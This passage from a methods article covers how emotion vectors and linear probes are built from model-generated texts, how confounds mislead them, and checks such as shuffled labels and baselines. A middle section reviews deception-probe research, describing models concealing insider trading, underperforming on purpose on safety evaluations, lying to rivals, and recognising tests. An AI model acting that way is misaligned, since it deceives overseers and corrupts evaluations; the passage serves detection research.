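If a single outside model writes all the texts, every subject model reads the same words. Hollowell used this approach to replicate the Claude study: Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories and Gemma 2 27B read them. This meant that Gemma 2 27B, a base model, did not need to be able to write stories on request.

Hollowell states that the resulting vectors describe how Gemma represents emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction", a limitation that applies to every result that depends on them. They may not describe how Gemma represents the emotion in a diary or a complaint to the council. Hollowell adds that the approach assumes Gemma's training data covered English fiction of the kind Claude writes. The page for *Gemma Emotion Vectors* includes a request that anyone who builds on the released vectors disclose where the stories came from, which seems a reasonable minimum.

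Using different models to write and read the texts has another advantage. A model might have habits of its own, such as describing a particular kind of weather whenever a character is gloomy, and it might recognise them when it reads its own stories. The vector would then work well on that model's prose for a reason that has little to do with gloom. Hollowell cites a 2025 warning by Zhang and Zhong about a similar circularity, in which models from one family both generate and evaluate the data, and points out that having Claude write and Gemma read avoids it.

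Both studies used the same generator and design, but Claude read its own stories in the original study, while Gemma read another model's. If models represent emotions more clearly in their own prose, this gave Claude an advantage. Having a third model write the stories for both would remove this difference, but only Anthropic could run that comparison, because outsiders cannot record Claude's activations.

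How well the texts match their eventual use also matters. *Reading Between The Lines* adapted the Claude study's method to track emotion through real depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before trial, and through depositions simulated by a language model. Emotion in the simulated testimony changed more smoothly and covered a narrower range. This may well be a shortcoming of the simulation, but a vector made from short stories could also respond differently to model-written testimony than to transcripts of people talking, which would itself produce a gap. The researchers call the measure exploratory and say it needs further validation.

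### Two generators and two readers

The arguments so far depend on how large d_ek is, and measuring it takes more than one corpus. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben and colleagues varied the writer and the reader separately. They used Apertus-8B, whose developers have published its training data and code as well as its weights, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, using a prompt close to the one in the Claude study, and then read both corpora. This gave four sets of emotion vectors, one for each combination of writer and reader, at nearly every layer.

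To judge the vectors, the team computed the principal components of each set. In the Claude study, the first component lined up with valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and the second with arousal, which is how activated it is (terror and excitement are high in arousal, and boredom and serenity are low). Van der Ben and colleagues correlated the first component with human ratings of valence and the second with human ratings of arousal, and reported the highest correlation at any layer. These are their peaks for arousal, with averages added:

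| Model reading | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Gemma | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.43 | |

The generator made a large difference. Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's raised the correlation by 0.28 when Apertus read them and by 0.20 when Gemma did, an average of 0.24. The reader made no difference on average, since the correlation averaged 0.31 for each. Nor was the correlation higher on average when a model read its own stories. It averaged 0.29 in those cases (0.17 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma), compared with 0.33 when each model read the other's stories (0.45 for Apertus and 0.21 for Gemma).

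Apertus and Gemma get similar results for arousal when they read the same stories. Gemma is ahead by 0.04 on Apertus's stories and behind by 0.04 on its own. If each model had read only its own stories, the results would have been 0.17 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma. Concluding from that gap that Gemma represents arousal much more strongly would have been wrong, or at least unsupported.

Valence depended much less than arousal on which model wrote the stories. Apertus peaked at 0.72 on its own stories and 0.76 on Gemma's, while Gemma peaked at 0.79 on Apertus's stories and 0.83 on its own. The generator effect is 0.04, the reader effect is 0.07, and own and borrowed stories have the same average. A generator can be good enough for one property and poor for another, and checking valence alone would not have revealed the problem with arousal.

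Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but they have not tested this. Apertus's stories are also longer, with an average of about 215 words and a maximum of 665, compared with 144 and 298 for Gemma's. The team averaged over every token in a story, so an emotional moment would count for less in a long one.

### How far to trust the crossed result

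One corpus from each generator is not enough to separate the generator's effect from chance. Nine stories per emotion are too few to cover all 100 topics in the design. The corpora therefore lacked the balance between topics and emotions that protected the Claude study, and some of the difference between them could come from which topics were paired with which emotions. A second corpus from each generator would have shown how much the correlations vary by chance.

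Choosing the best layer also inflates the correlations. With about 171 emotions and no real relationship, a correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.08. Each peak is the best of 31 layers for Apertus or 40 for Gemma, so values of 0.17 and 0.21 are not far above what chance could produce. The method may have barely detected arousal in Apertus's stories.

The layer-by-layer results allow a comparison that doesn't rely on picking the best layer. Two-thirds of the way through each model, roughly the depth used in the Claude study, Gemma's stories still come out ahead:

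| Model reading | Layer | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 21 of 32 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Gemma | 28 of 42 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The average generator effect is now 0.11, less than half the figure from the peaks. One layer later in Apertus the order reverses, with 0.16 on Apertus's stories and 0.06 on Gemma's, and one layer after that Gemma's stories lead again by 0.28. Such jumps suggest that arousal sometimes moves off the second component and onto another that the team did not examine. The direction of the generator effect holds up at most layers, but its size is uncertain. (The same results include slightly higher peaks than the ones the paper discusses, 0.21 for Apertus on its own stories and 0.43 for Gemma on its own. Using them would make the generator effect 0.23.)

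The correlations with valence also differed between the two corpora at some layers, which can't be seen from the peaks. At layer 12 of Gemma, the correlation was 0.77 on Gemma's stories and 0.06 on Apertus's. At layer 20 of Apertus, it was 0.62 on Apertus's stories and 0.20 on Gemma's. In both examples the model did better on its own stories, an advantage that didn't appear in the peaks, but the gap had closed one layer later in Gemma and reversed two layers later in Apertus. A researcher who chose one of these layers in advance and used only one corpus could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model represents valence there, depending on the corpus.

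Hollowell's Claude-written corpus gave a correlation with arousal of 0.67 in the larger Gemma model. Hollowell treats this as a third value consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that the strength of arousal depends on the corpus. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that Claude conveys arousal in writing better than Gemma does, because the corpus was also more than a hundred times larger, and the model and the main set of human ratings were different.

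The crossed design shows, for these two models only, that the choice of stories affected the measured strength of arousal more than which model read them, and that self-written stories had no consistent advantage. Even this limited result makes it hard to defend a comparison in which each model reads only its own stories.

### People as writers

Van der Ben and colleagues used two corpora, both generated by language models, and they say stimuli independent of any model would be a stronger control. People could write these stimuli, which would also address the concern that a vector captures emotion only as a language model portrays it.

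The main obstacle to having people write the texts is time. At about 125 words each, the 205,200 stories in the Claude study come to some 26 million words, which would take a person producing 1,000 usable words an hour around 13 years of full-time work. The smaller design, with nine stories for each of 171 emotions, would take the same person about five weeks, and a study of 20 emotions would take days. People are a realistic choice for a test set or a small comparison corpus, even if they can't supply the main one.

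Human authors also have stylistic habits, so each contributor should write about every emotion or a balanced selection. If one writes all the afraid stories and another all the calm ones, style is confounded with emotion. Contributors also have to avoid the banned emotion words and write the stories themselves instead of giving the prompt to a chatbot. Using existing text takes less work, but it gives up control over topics, which was the reason for having stories written to order.

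### Several generators

Using several generators reduces d_ek, the part of the vector that comes from a generator's habits. If the generators' habits are unrelated, d_ek is divided by the square root of the number of generators, so two would reduce it by about 30 per cent and four would halve it. The reduction is likely to be smaller in practice, because language models learn from much of the same text and some train on one another's output. If all of them give frightened characters a racing heart, averaging does not remove that detail from the vector.

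Each generator, like each topic, has to contribute the same share of texts to every emotion, or its general style no longer cancels out. Screening can upset this balance if it removes texts unevenly, which is another reason to record what was discarded. Adding a weak writer may also do harm. Given the results above, adding Apertus's stories to Gemma's could well do more to blur differences in arousal than to remove Gemma's habits.

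It is still unknown whether a different generator would change the vectors from a corpus as large as Claude's. Hollowell notes that the evidence is mixed. Van der Ben and colleagues found that arousal varied with the corpus, while Maheswaran and Desarkar reported in 2026 that emotion vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss. Hollowell proposes regenerating the stories with a second model, or having people write them, and then extracting the vectors again with every other step unchanged. Researchers could then drop the qualification about Claude's fiction if the geometry stayed the same, or replace that general warning with a measurement of the change if it didn't.

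A researcher starting a new corpus can build in a version of this test without generating more stories. The researcher can have two generators each write 600 stories per emotion on the same topics, instead of having one write 1,200, and make a separate vector from each set. Two random halves of a single generator's stories will also give slightly different vectors, so that difference must be the baseline. If the vectors from the two generators differ by much more, the choice of generator matters for that emotion.

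## How stimulus texts can mislead a probe

If stories by two generators give clearly different vectors for the same emotion, the texts must differ in something besides the emotion. The earlier example with two-entry activations shows how such a difference gets into a vector. The average activation was (3, 1) for afraid texts and (1, 1) for calm ones, which gave the vector (2, 0). Now suppose short sentences raise the second entry from 1 to 3, and the generator writes every afraid text in short sentences and every calm text in long ones. The averages become (3, 3) and (1, 1), so the vector and the midpoint are both (2, 2).

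A calm text in short sentences might have the activation (1, 4). Subtracting the midpoint gives (−1, 2), so the score is 2 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 2, and the probe classifies the text as afraid. Yet the activation's first entry, the only one related to fear, is the same as for an average calm text. The original vector would have given the text a score of −2.

Testing the probe on held-out stories from the same generator wouldn't reveal the problem, because fear and short sentences go together in those stories too. Training a probe instead of subtracting averages can make it rely even more on sentence length. If the entries for fear and sentence length vary independently within each group, with variances of 1 and 0.25, Fisher's discriminant is (2, 8), so sentence length gets four times the weight of fear. Training gives the most weight to the cue that separates the groups most consistently, which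 in generated text may be a feature of style.

### What tends to vary with the label

Stock phrasing is the most obvious risk. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages and found that the first samples relied too much on particular words. They then had the model invent varied situations before writing messages, and asked for different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also discarded messages that a word-counting classifier could label from giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial".

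A word-counting classifier also gives a rough idea of how much a probe could achieve from vocabulary alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies correctly identified which of ten emotions was described in 54.6 per cent of texts, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A probe on static token embeddings did equally well, and the best probe on later activations reached 63.6 per cent. Word frequencies were therefore enough to reach all but nine points of the best probe's accuracy, though this doesn't show that the probe relied on individual words.

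Stereotyped depictions can make a vector miss part of an emotion, whereas stock phrases can add something extra to it. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) repeats a caution from the Claude emotion study that covers both errors, that nobody can be certain the vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend". If every frightened character has a pounding heart, the vector may miss someone who is quietly afraid of a test result. Uneven use of such physical signs may also be why arousal depended so much on the generator in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*.

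Generators also tend to state things explicitly. One of McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes messages, a complaint about a building site, includes the words "This endangers us all". A real user asking about a drug dose might not mention danger. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the researchers' probes, so the generated texts had lacked something, though not necessarily messages that leave the danger unstated. Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand for contrived depictions and wrong labels. But a reader who judges stories one at a time can easily miss that the same gesture appears in hundreds of them, because it is plausible in each.

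Groups of texts can also differ in length unintentionally. When a researcher averages activations over a text's tokens, the average for a longer text includes more late tokens, whose activations draw on more context. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) set out to compare test questions with ordinary chat messages and found that the questions had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113. Devbunova then selected chat messages that matched the questions in length before training a probe.

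But a strong correlation with length does not prove that length is responsible. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method that scores attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, by their activity when a model gives biased answers. The model was asked which of two social groups was, for example, more trustworthy, and its answer counted as unfair if it named a group and fair if it declined to choose. Naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose, and in one of the two models the heads' fairness scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based on length alone.

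Alam predicted that length would explain the scores, and tested this by asking the same 60 questions with four different prompts. When the prompt asked for one short sentence, length explained only 1 per cent of the variation in the scores, but the scores still had a correlation of about 0.7 with the fairness label. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained 64 per cent of the variation. The scores are for attention heads, not probes, but the same mistake is possible with any measurement on texts whose label and length are correlated.

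The instruction that produced a text can have such a large effect because attention carries information from it into the activations that follow. With paired instructions, the vector includes honesty and everything else the instruction changes, such as the role the model is playing and whether the statement follows the instruction.

The subject model also assigns some texts a higher probability than others. Its activations are used to predict the next token, so they may well differ between predictable and surprising text. True statements tend to be more predictable than false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the honest answer was more probable than the false one in 83 per cent of matched pairs of answers to the same question. An emotion corpus could have a similar imbalance if the generator described calm in common phrases and terror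 in unusual ones. Checking for this takes little extra computation, because the run that records the activations also computes the probability of every token.

### Lie detectors trained on simple contrasts

Researchers have tested lie detectors on many kinds of text, and the results show how these confounds can affect a probe in practice. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple sets of texts in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One used paired instructions to be honest or dishonest, followed by true scientific facts. The other contained responses to short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

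Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes in more realistic settings where Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

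A probe's success in a new setting is better evidence than its success on more texts like the training texts, because a confound in the training texts may be absent from the new setting, though it may also be present. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes the underperformance setting as one where the model is told to do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others. A probe that detected the instruction could therefore do well both in that setting and on the paired instructions.

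### The stress test

Von Klinski and colleagues wrote new texts to find out what such probes detect. They asked a model each question twice, once with the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) "You are a helpful assistant" and once with a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the model answers no as the assistant and yes as the conspiracy theorist. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a character from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and a medieval physician. Their prompts describe the role but do not dictate the answers.

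A language model and the first author checked the answers, which left 1,486 questions. Two answers per question from each of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) gave a total of 8,916 answers. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant.

Von Klinski and colleagues point out that every true answer in this dataset follows the assistant system prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the persona alone. They therefore made a second version in which the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt.

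They also wrote three smaller sets, each of which pits truth against one suspected confound:

- In the compliance set, the model has to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give the answer away.
- The likelihood set is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, mostly answered wrongly, the false answer to the next question is more probable than the true one in every example.
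- In the persona-belief set, the model plays a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with this belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues evaluated eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. These are the AUCs for six of the ten on Llama 3.3 70B, where a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones:

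| Training texts | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
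| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two rows use Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training sets, on the same Llama model that gave AUCs above 0.95 in their own tests. The paired-instruction probe seems to work with separate prompts, but its AUC falls from 0.862 to 0.438 with a shared persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328. These probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, so the drop isn't simply due to pasting one answer after a prompt that didn't produce it.

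On the compliance set, all the earlier probes scored below 0.5 except one, and that probe's scores were reversed on other tests, with an AUC of 0.196 on the personas with separate prompts. In most of the training texts, the honest statement is also what the model should say, so honesty and compliance get the same label. The answer in the required brackets is presumably also the more probable one, so this set doesn't fully separate compliance from likelihood. But two probes with perfect scores on the likelihood set scored only 0.141 and 0.105 on compliance, which suggests that likelihood doesn't fully explain the results.

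Confounds in the same texts can also mislead a probe in one subject model and not in another. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4.

Someone could defend the earlier probes by arguing that a lie is an insincere statement, whether or not it is false. A conspiracy theorist who says the landing was staged is wrong but sincere, and would be insincere in saying that it was real. Under the shared prompt, a probe for insincerity should therefore rate the true answer as more of a lie than the false one, as the "Did you lie?" probe does. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because users receive the same false information whether or not the speaker is sincere. The objection is reasonable for the persona texts, but it doesn't apply to the compliance set, because a correct sum in the wrong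 brackets isn't a lie under either definition.

The new probe is also linear, and its training texts include simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The important addition is a set of forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "No" follows the instruction and is far more probable, but it is labeled dishonest, while "Yes" is labeled honest. A probe that mistook compliance or likelihood for honesty would therefore get these examples wrong.

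Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance sets are unsurprising, since the training texts broke those same correlations. The persona results are better evidence, because the training texts contain no personas. The new probe's AUC on the persona texts was at least 0.900 in all three models, and no earlier probe matched that. Adding forced-opposite questions alone to the statements about cities and Spanish words raised the shared-prompt AUC from 0.885 to 0.975, so the extra topic was not the reason for the improvement. The probe still performs poorly in some cases, such as for a wizard from the Harry Potter books in Gemma 3, where its AUC was 0.693.

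### Which parts of a probe carry over

Yoo and Skapars approached the problem through the probe's weights. They trained a probe on 231 of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play responses, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on three other deception datasets. The probe's AUC was 0.874 on an easy dataset, but only 0.706 on one where the model, acting as a trader, had to report whether it had used inside information, and 0.606 on one where the model had instructions to underperform.

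The activations did contain the relevant information. Yoo and Skapars computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations and, using only those components, trained new probes on labelled examples from the test settings. The AUCs rose to 0.936 and 0.869. The original probe had therefore learned a direction from the role-play texts that worked on those texts but not in the test settings.

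To find a better direction, the researchers kept training on the role-play texts but restricted the probe to a few components. They first chose these by repeatedly adding whichever component most improved the AUC on labelled test examples. With about 15 components, the probe reached an AUC of 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance. These figures serve as an upper limit for anyone without labelled test examples, since the selection depends on them.

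They then tried choosing components by meaning. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It rated four of the five components that the original probe weighted most heavily at 3 or 4, because they seemed to reflect surface features such as an explicit "No" or a forceful style. The components that helped in more than one test setting included one that contrasted deflecting a question with giving details and one that involved hedged, defensive wording.

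Nineteen components got the highest rating given, a 6, in two separate runs. A probe restricted to them had an AUC of 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the upper limit. On underperformance its AUC was 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both.

The descriptions are only a partial guide, though. One of the components that helped in two settings apparently contrasts talk of illness with work projects, and GPT-5-mini rated it 3. Either the description missed something or the component helped by accident. Yoo and Skapars also used only one small model and one set of training texts, and they didn't check what any component represents by altering it while the model was running. Still, the method can reveal confounds that nobody listed in advance, including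 ones missing from a neutral set.

### Breaking the correlation in the texts

The more direct remedy is to write texts that break the usual pairing of confound and label. In the two-entry example, this means adding afraid texts in long sentences, which average (3, 1), and calm texts in short sentences, which average (1, 3). If all four kinds of text are equally common, the afraid texts average (3, 2), the calm texts average (1, 2), and the vector is (2, 0) again.

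Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this remedy in a game where the confounding is complete. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUC of a for the truth there has an AUC of exactly 1 − a for the required answer.

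In a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu had trained to lie to rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from breaking the correlation in the ally-only data. The game also states the true value in the prompt, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

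A probe can be perfectly accurate on held-out conversations and still fail when one detail of them changes. In another of Jayabahu's results, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. When the same conversations were with rivals instead, one probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Devbunova applied the remedy to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite chat messages in the format of benchmark questions. A standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the test prompts in conversational form. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and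 purpose classified 7.2 per cent of the rewritten messages and 100 per cent of the conversational test prompts as tests.

Rewriting texts can introduce new confounds, however. Each of Devbunova's four groups comes from a different source. For instance, the conversational test prompts are opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and every ordinary message in benchmark format is a DeepSeek rewrite. The retrained probe could therefore have reached its scores by learning to recognise the sources. Some rewrites also contained filled-in answers at first, and at that stage the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. The extent of the format problem became clear only after Devbunova removed the answers.

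Some correlations are hard to remove by balancing the texts, because examples of one feature without the other are rare. In Alam's one-sentence answers, the fairness label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases, since choosing a group nearly always means naming it.

Researchers also have to suspect a confound before they can write texts that control for it. Alam suspected length, but the experiment suggested that the confound was the prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests, with AUCs of at least 0.990, but scored 0.171 on the personas with a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they have not identified.

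## Checking that a vector tracks the intended concept

Researchers can't list every confound in advance, so they also test the finished vector. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Each can expose a particular kind of error, but a vector can pass several and still contain something besides the concept.

Many of the examples come from Hollowell's replication, which ran stories written by Claude through Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell computed a vector with 4,608 entries for each of the 171 emotions at each of Gemma's 46 layers. The main results come from layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

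### Reading the texts

Reading a sample of stories shows whether they convey the intended emotion, as nearly all of those in Hollowell's sample did, but not what the vector derived from them represents. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also checked which tokens in the training stories activated each vector most. These tokens were mainly in the parts that express the emotion or let a reader infer it, which the researchers took as a sign that the vectors mostly represent the emotion, though they expected some confounds to remain.

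This makes it unlikely that a vector responds to something spread evenly through a story, such as its genre. It doesn't rule out that the vector responds to a stock gesture. In many of the stories about nervousness, characters show it by wiping sweaty palms, so a vector for sweaty palms would also be active in the passages where a character is nervous.

### Shuffled labels

With 200 texts and 4,608 entries per activation, a linear probe has enough weights that it can nearly always separate two groups of texts perfectly, even if the groups were assigned at random. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the labels, training the probe again and testing it on held-out texts, where the score should fall to chance. If the probe scores much higher with the real labels than it does across hundreds of shuffles, the result is unlikely to be luck.

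Hollowell also used shuffling to test how well the emotion vectors match human ratings. Across the 45 emotions with ratings, the first principal component of the vectors at layer 31 correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.72, and the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.67. None of the 5,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high for either pair.

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything in the text, including confounds. If sentence length correlates with the label, a probe that detects only short sentences will still outperform one trained on shuffled labels. To test for a particular confound, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that preserves its correlation with the label.

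*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes detect more than an activation's position in the model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether an activation from that reasoning will recover the answer when the researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. To measure how well, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate and breaks the other links between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes did better than the controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An emotion researcher could similarly shuffle labels among stories of the same length to measure how well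 a probe can do from length alone.

### Control tasks

A probe can memorise a label for each word and apply it when the word recurs in new texts. Shuffling labels between texts does not detect this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test that does in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a meaningless version of the task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence.

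A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
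| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the large network also scores 92.8 per cent on the nonsense task, so its 97.3 per cent on the real one is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

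Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single tag in the control task, which makes the task unnaturally easy for a probe that memorises and may make the comparison unfair. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes only from the probe. Its own method, which obtains labels by prompting the model, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst method in the study, yet the other experiments indicated that it was the best on what selectivity is meant to measure. Activations contain the identity of the word, so a method can do well on a control task by reading that identity from them.

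*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, so the measure penalises memorisation. The paper argues that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, though the term now has a looser meaning. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that the same word always get the same label. This is closer to ordinary shuffling, and it wouldn't detect a probe that memorises words.

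For concept vectors, control tasks matter most when the researcher has trained a flexible probe, because a difference of means has much less capacity to memorise. High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds with either method. Sentence length, for example, is a real property of the text, so a probe meant to detect fear could be highly selective even if it detects sentence length instead.

### Random directions

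Random directions are a simple baseline for checking an emotion vector. In a space with 4,608 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given emotion vector is typically about 0.015, positive or negative, so the random direction contains almost nothing of the emotion. If random directions do as well on a test as the emotion vectors do, the test isn't measuring emotion.

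Hollowell needed this baseline to interpret a result that looks discouraging on its own. In a large collection of documents, 51.5 per cent of the emotion vectors' highest scores fell on numerals, punctuation marks, spaces or function words such as "the". For 200 random directions, the figure was 66.0 per cent. Extreme scores therefore tend to fall on such tokens whatever the direction, and the emotion vectors peaked on content words more often than the random directions did.

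However, outperforming a random direction is only weak evidence that a vector tracks an emotion. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an emotion vector is computed from differences among real stories, whereas a random direction is not. A harder baseline would be the difference of means between first-person and third-person stories, balanced for emotion. It would use the same stories and the same arithmetic, but group the stories by narrative person instead of emotion.

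### Static token embeddings

The next baseline uses none of the model's layers. Hollowell looked up Gemma's static embedding for every token in the stories and averaged the embeddings from the 50th token onward. The remaining steps were the same as before, including removing components found in neutral dialogues. Averaging ignores word order, so the resulting vectors depend only on which tokens each emotion's stories contain and how often.

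To compare the two sets of vectors, Hollowell computed the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions, first with the embedding vectors and then with the layer 31 vectors. The first row of the table is the cosine similarity between the two resulting grids of pairwise similarities.

| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the geometry at layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
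| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Variance in the first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Variance in the second component | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Similarity of "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.954 | 0.965 |

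Much of the vectors' geometry comes from the words in the stories. Claude uses much the same vocabulary for afraid characters as for scared ones, which is enough to make the two vectors nearly identical, even though the prompt bans the emotion words. Training also tends to give related words similar embeddings, so "trembling" and "shaking" can push a vector in similar directions before the model has processed a single sentence.

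A sensible geometry can't show whether layer 31 contains only vocabulary or also information about the plot. A model that followed the plot of every story would put "afraid" next to "scared", as would one that tracked only vocabulary, and the geometry would look much the same. Sofroniew and colleagues thought that a simple embedding model might find similar structure, and treated their own geometry as a sanity check.

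The layers in between changed this geometry surprisingly little at first. Similarity to layer 31 averaged 0.887 over the first 12 layers, barely higher than before any layers were applied, and 0.898 over the next ten. It then rose to 0.978 in layers 22 to 26 and 0.999 in layers 27 to 34.

The human ratings show a larger effect of depth. For valence, the shared variance (the squared correlation) rises from 23 per cent with static embeddings to 52 per cent at layer 31. For arousal, it rises from 3 to 45 per cent.

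The evidence for Hollowell's conclusion that the network has to build arousal for itself is weaker than it looks in the table, though the conclusion may be right. With only 45 rated emotions, a measured correlation of 0.179 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45. The measured correlation is 0.282 before the neutral components are removed. The table also covers only the second component. In layers 0 to 26, arousal aligned better with the first or third component than with the second, and the same could be true of the embeddings. Checking several components of the embedding vectors for arousal would settle this.

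An embedding baseline takes little compute because it needs only the model's table of embeddings, so it would be worth running for any concept vector. If a result is just as strong with static embeddings, the researcher has no grounds for attributing it to the model's later computation.

### Unrelated natural text

Every check so far uses the stories that produced the vectors. Running the vectors over unrelated documents can reveal errors that tests on held-out stories miss, because a generator's habits are less likely to correlate with the emotion in those documents.

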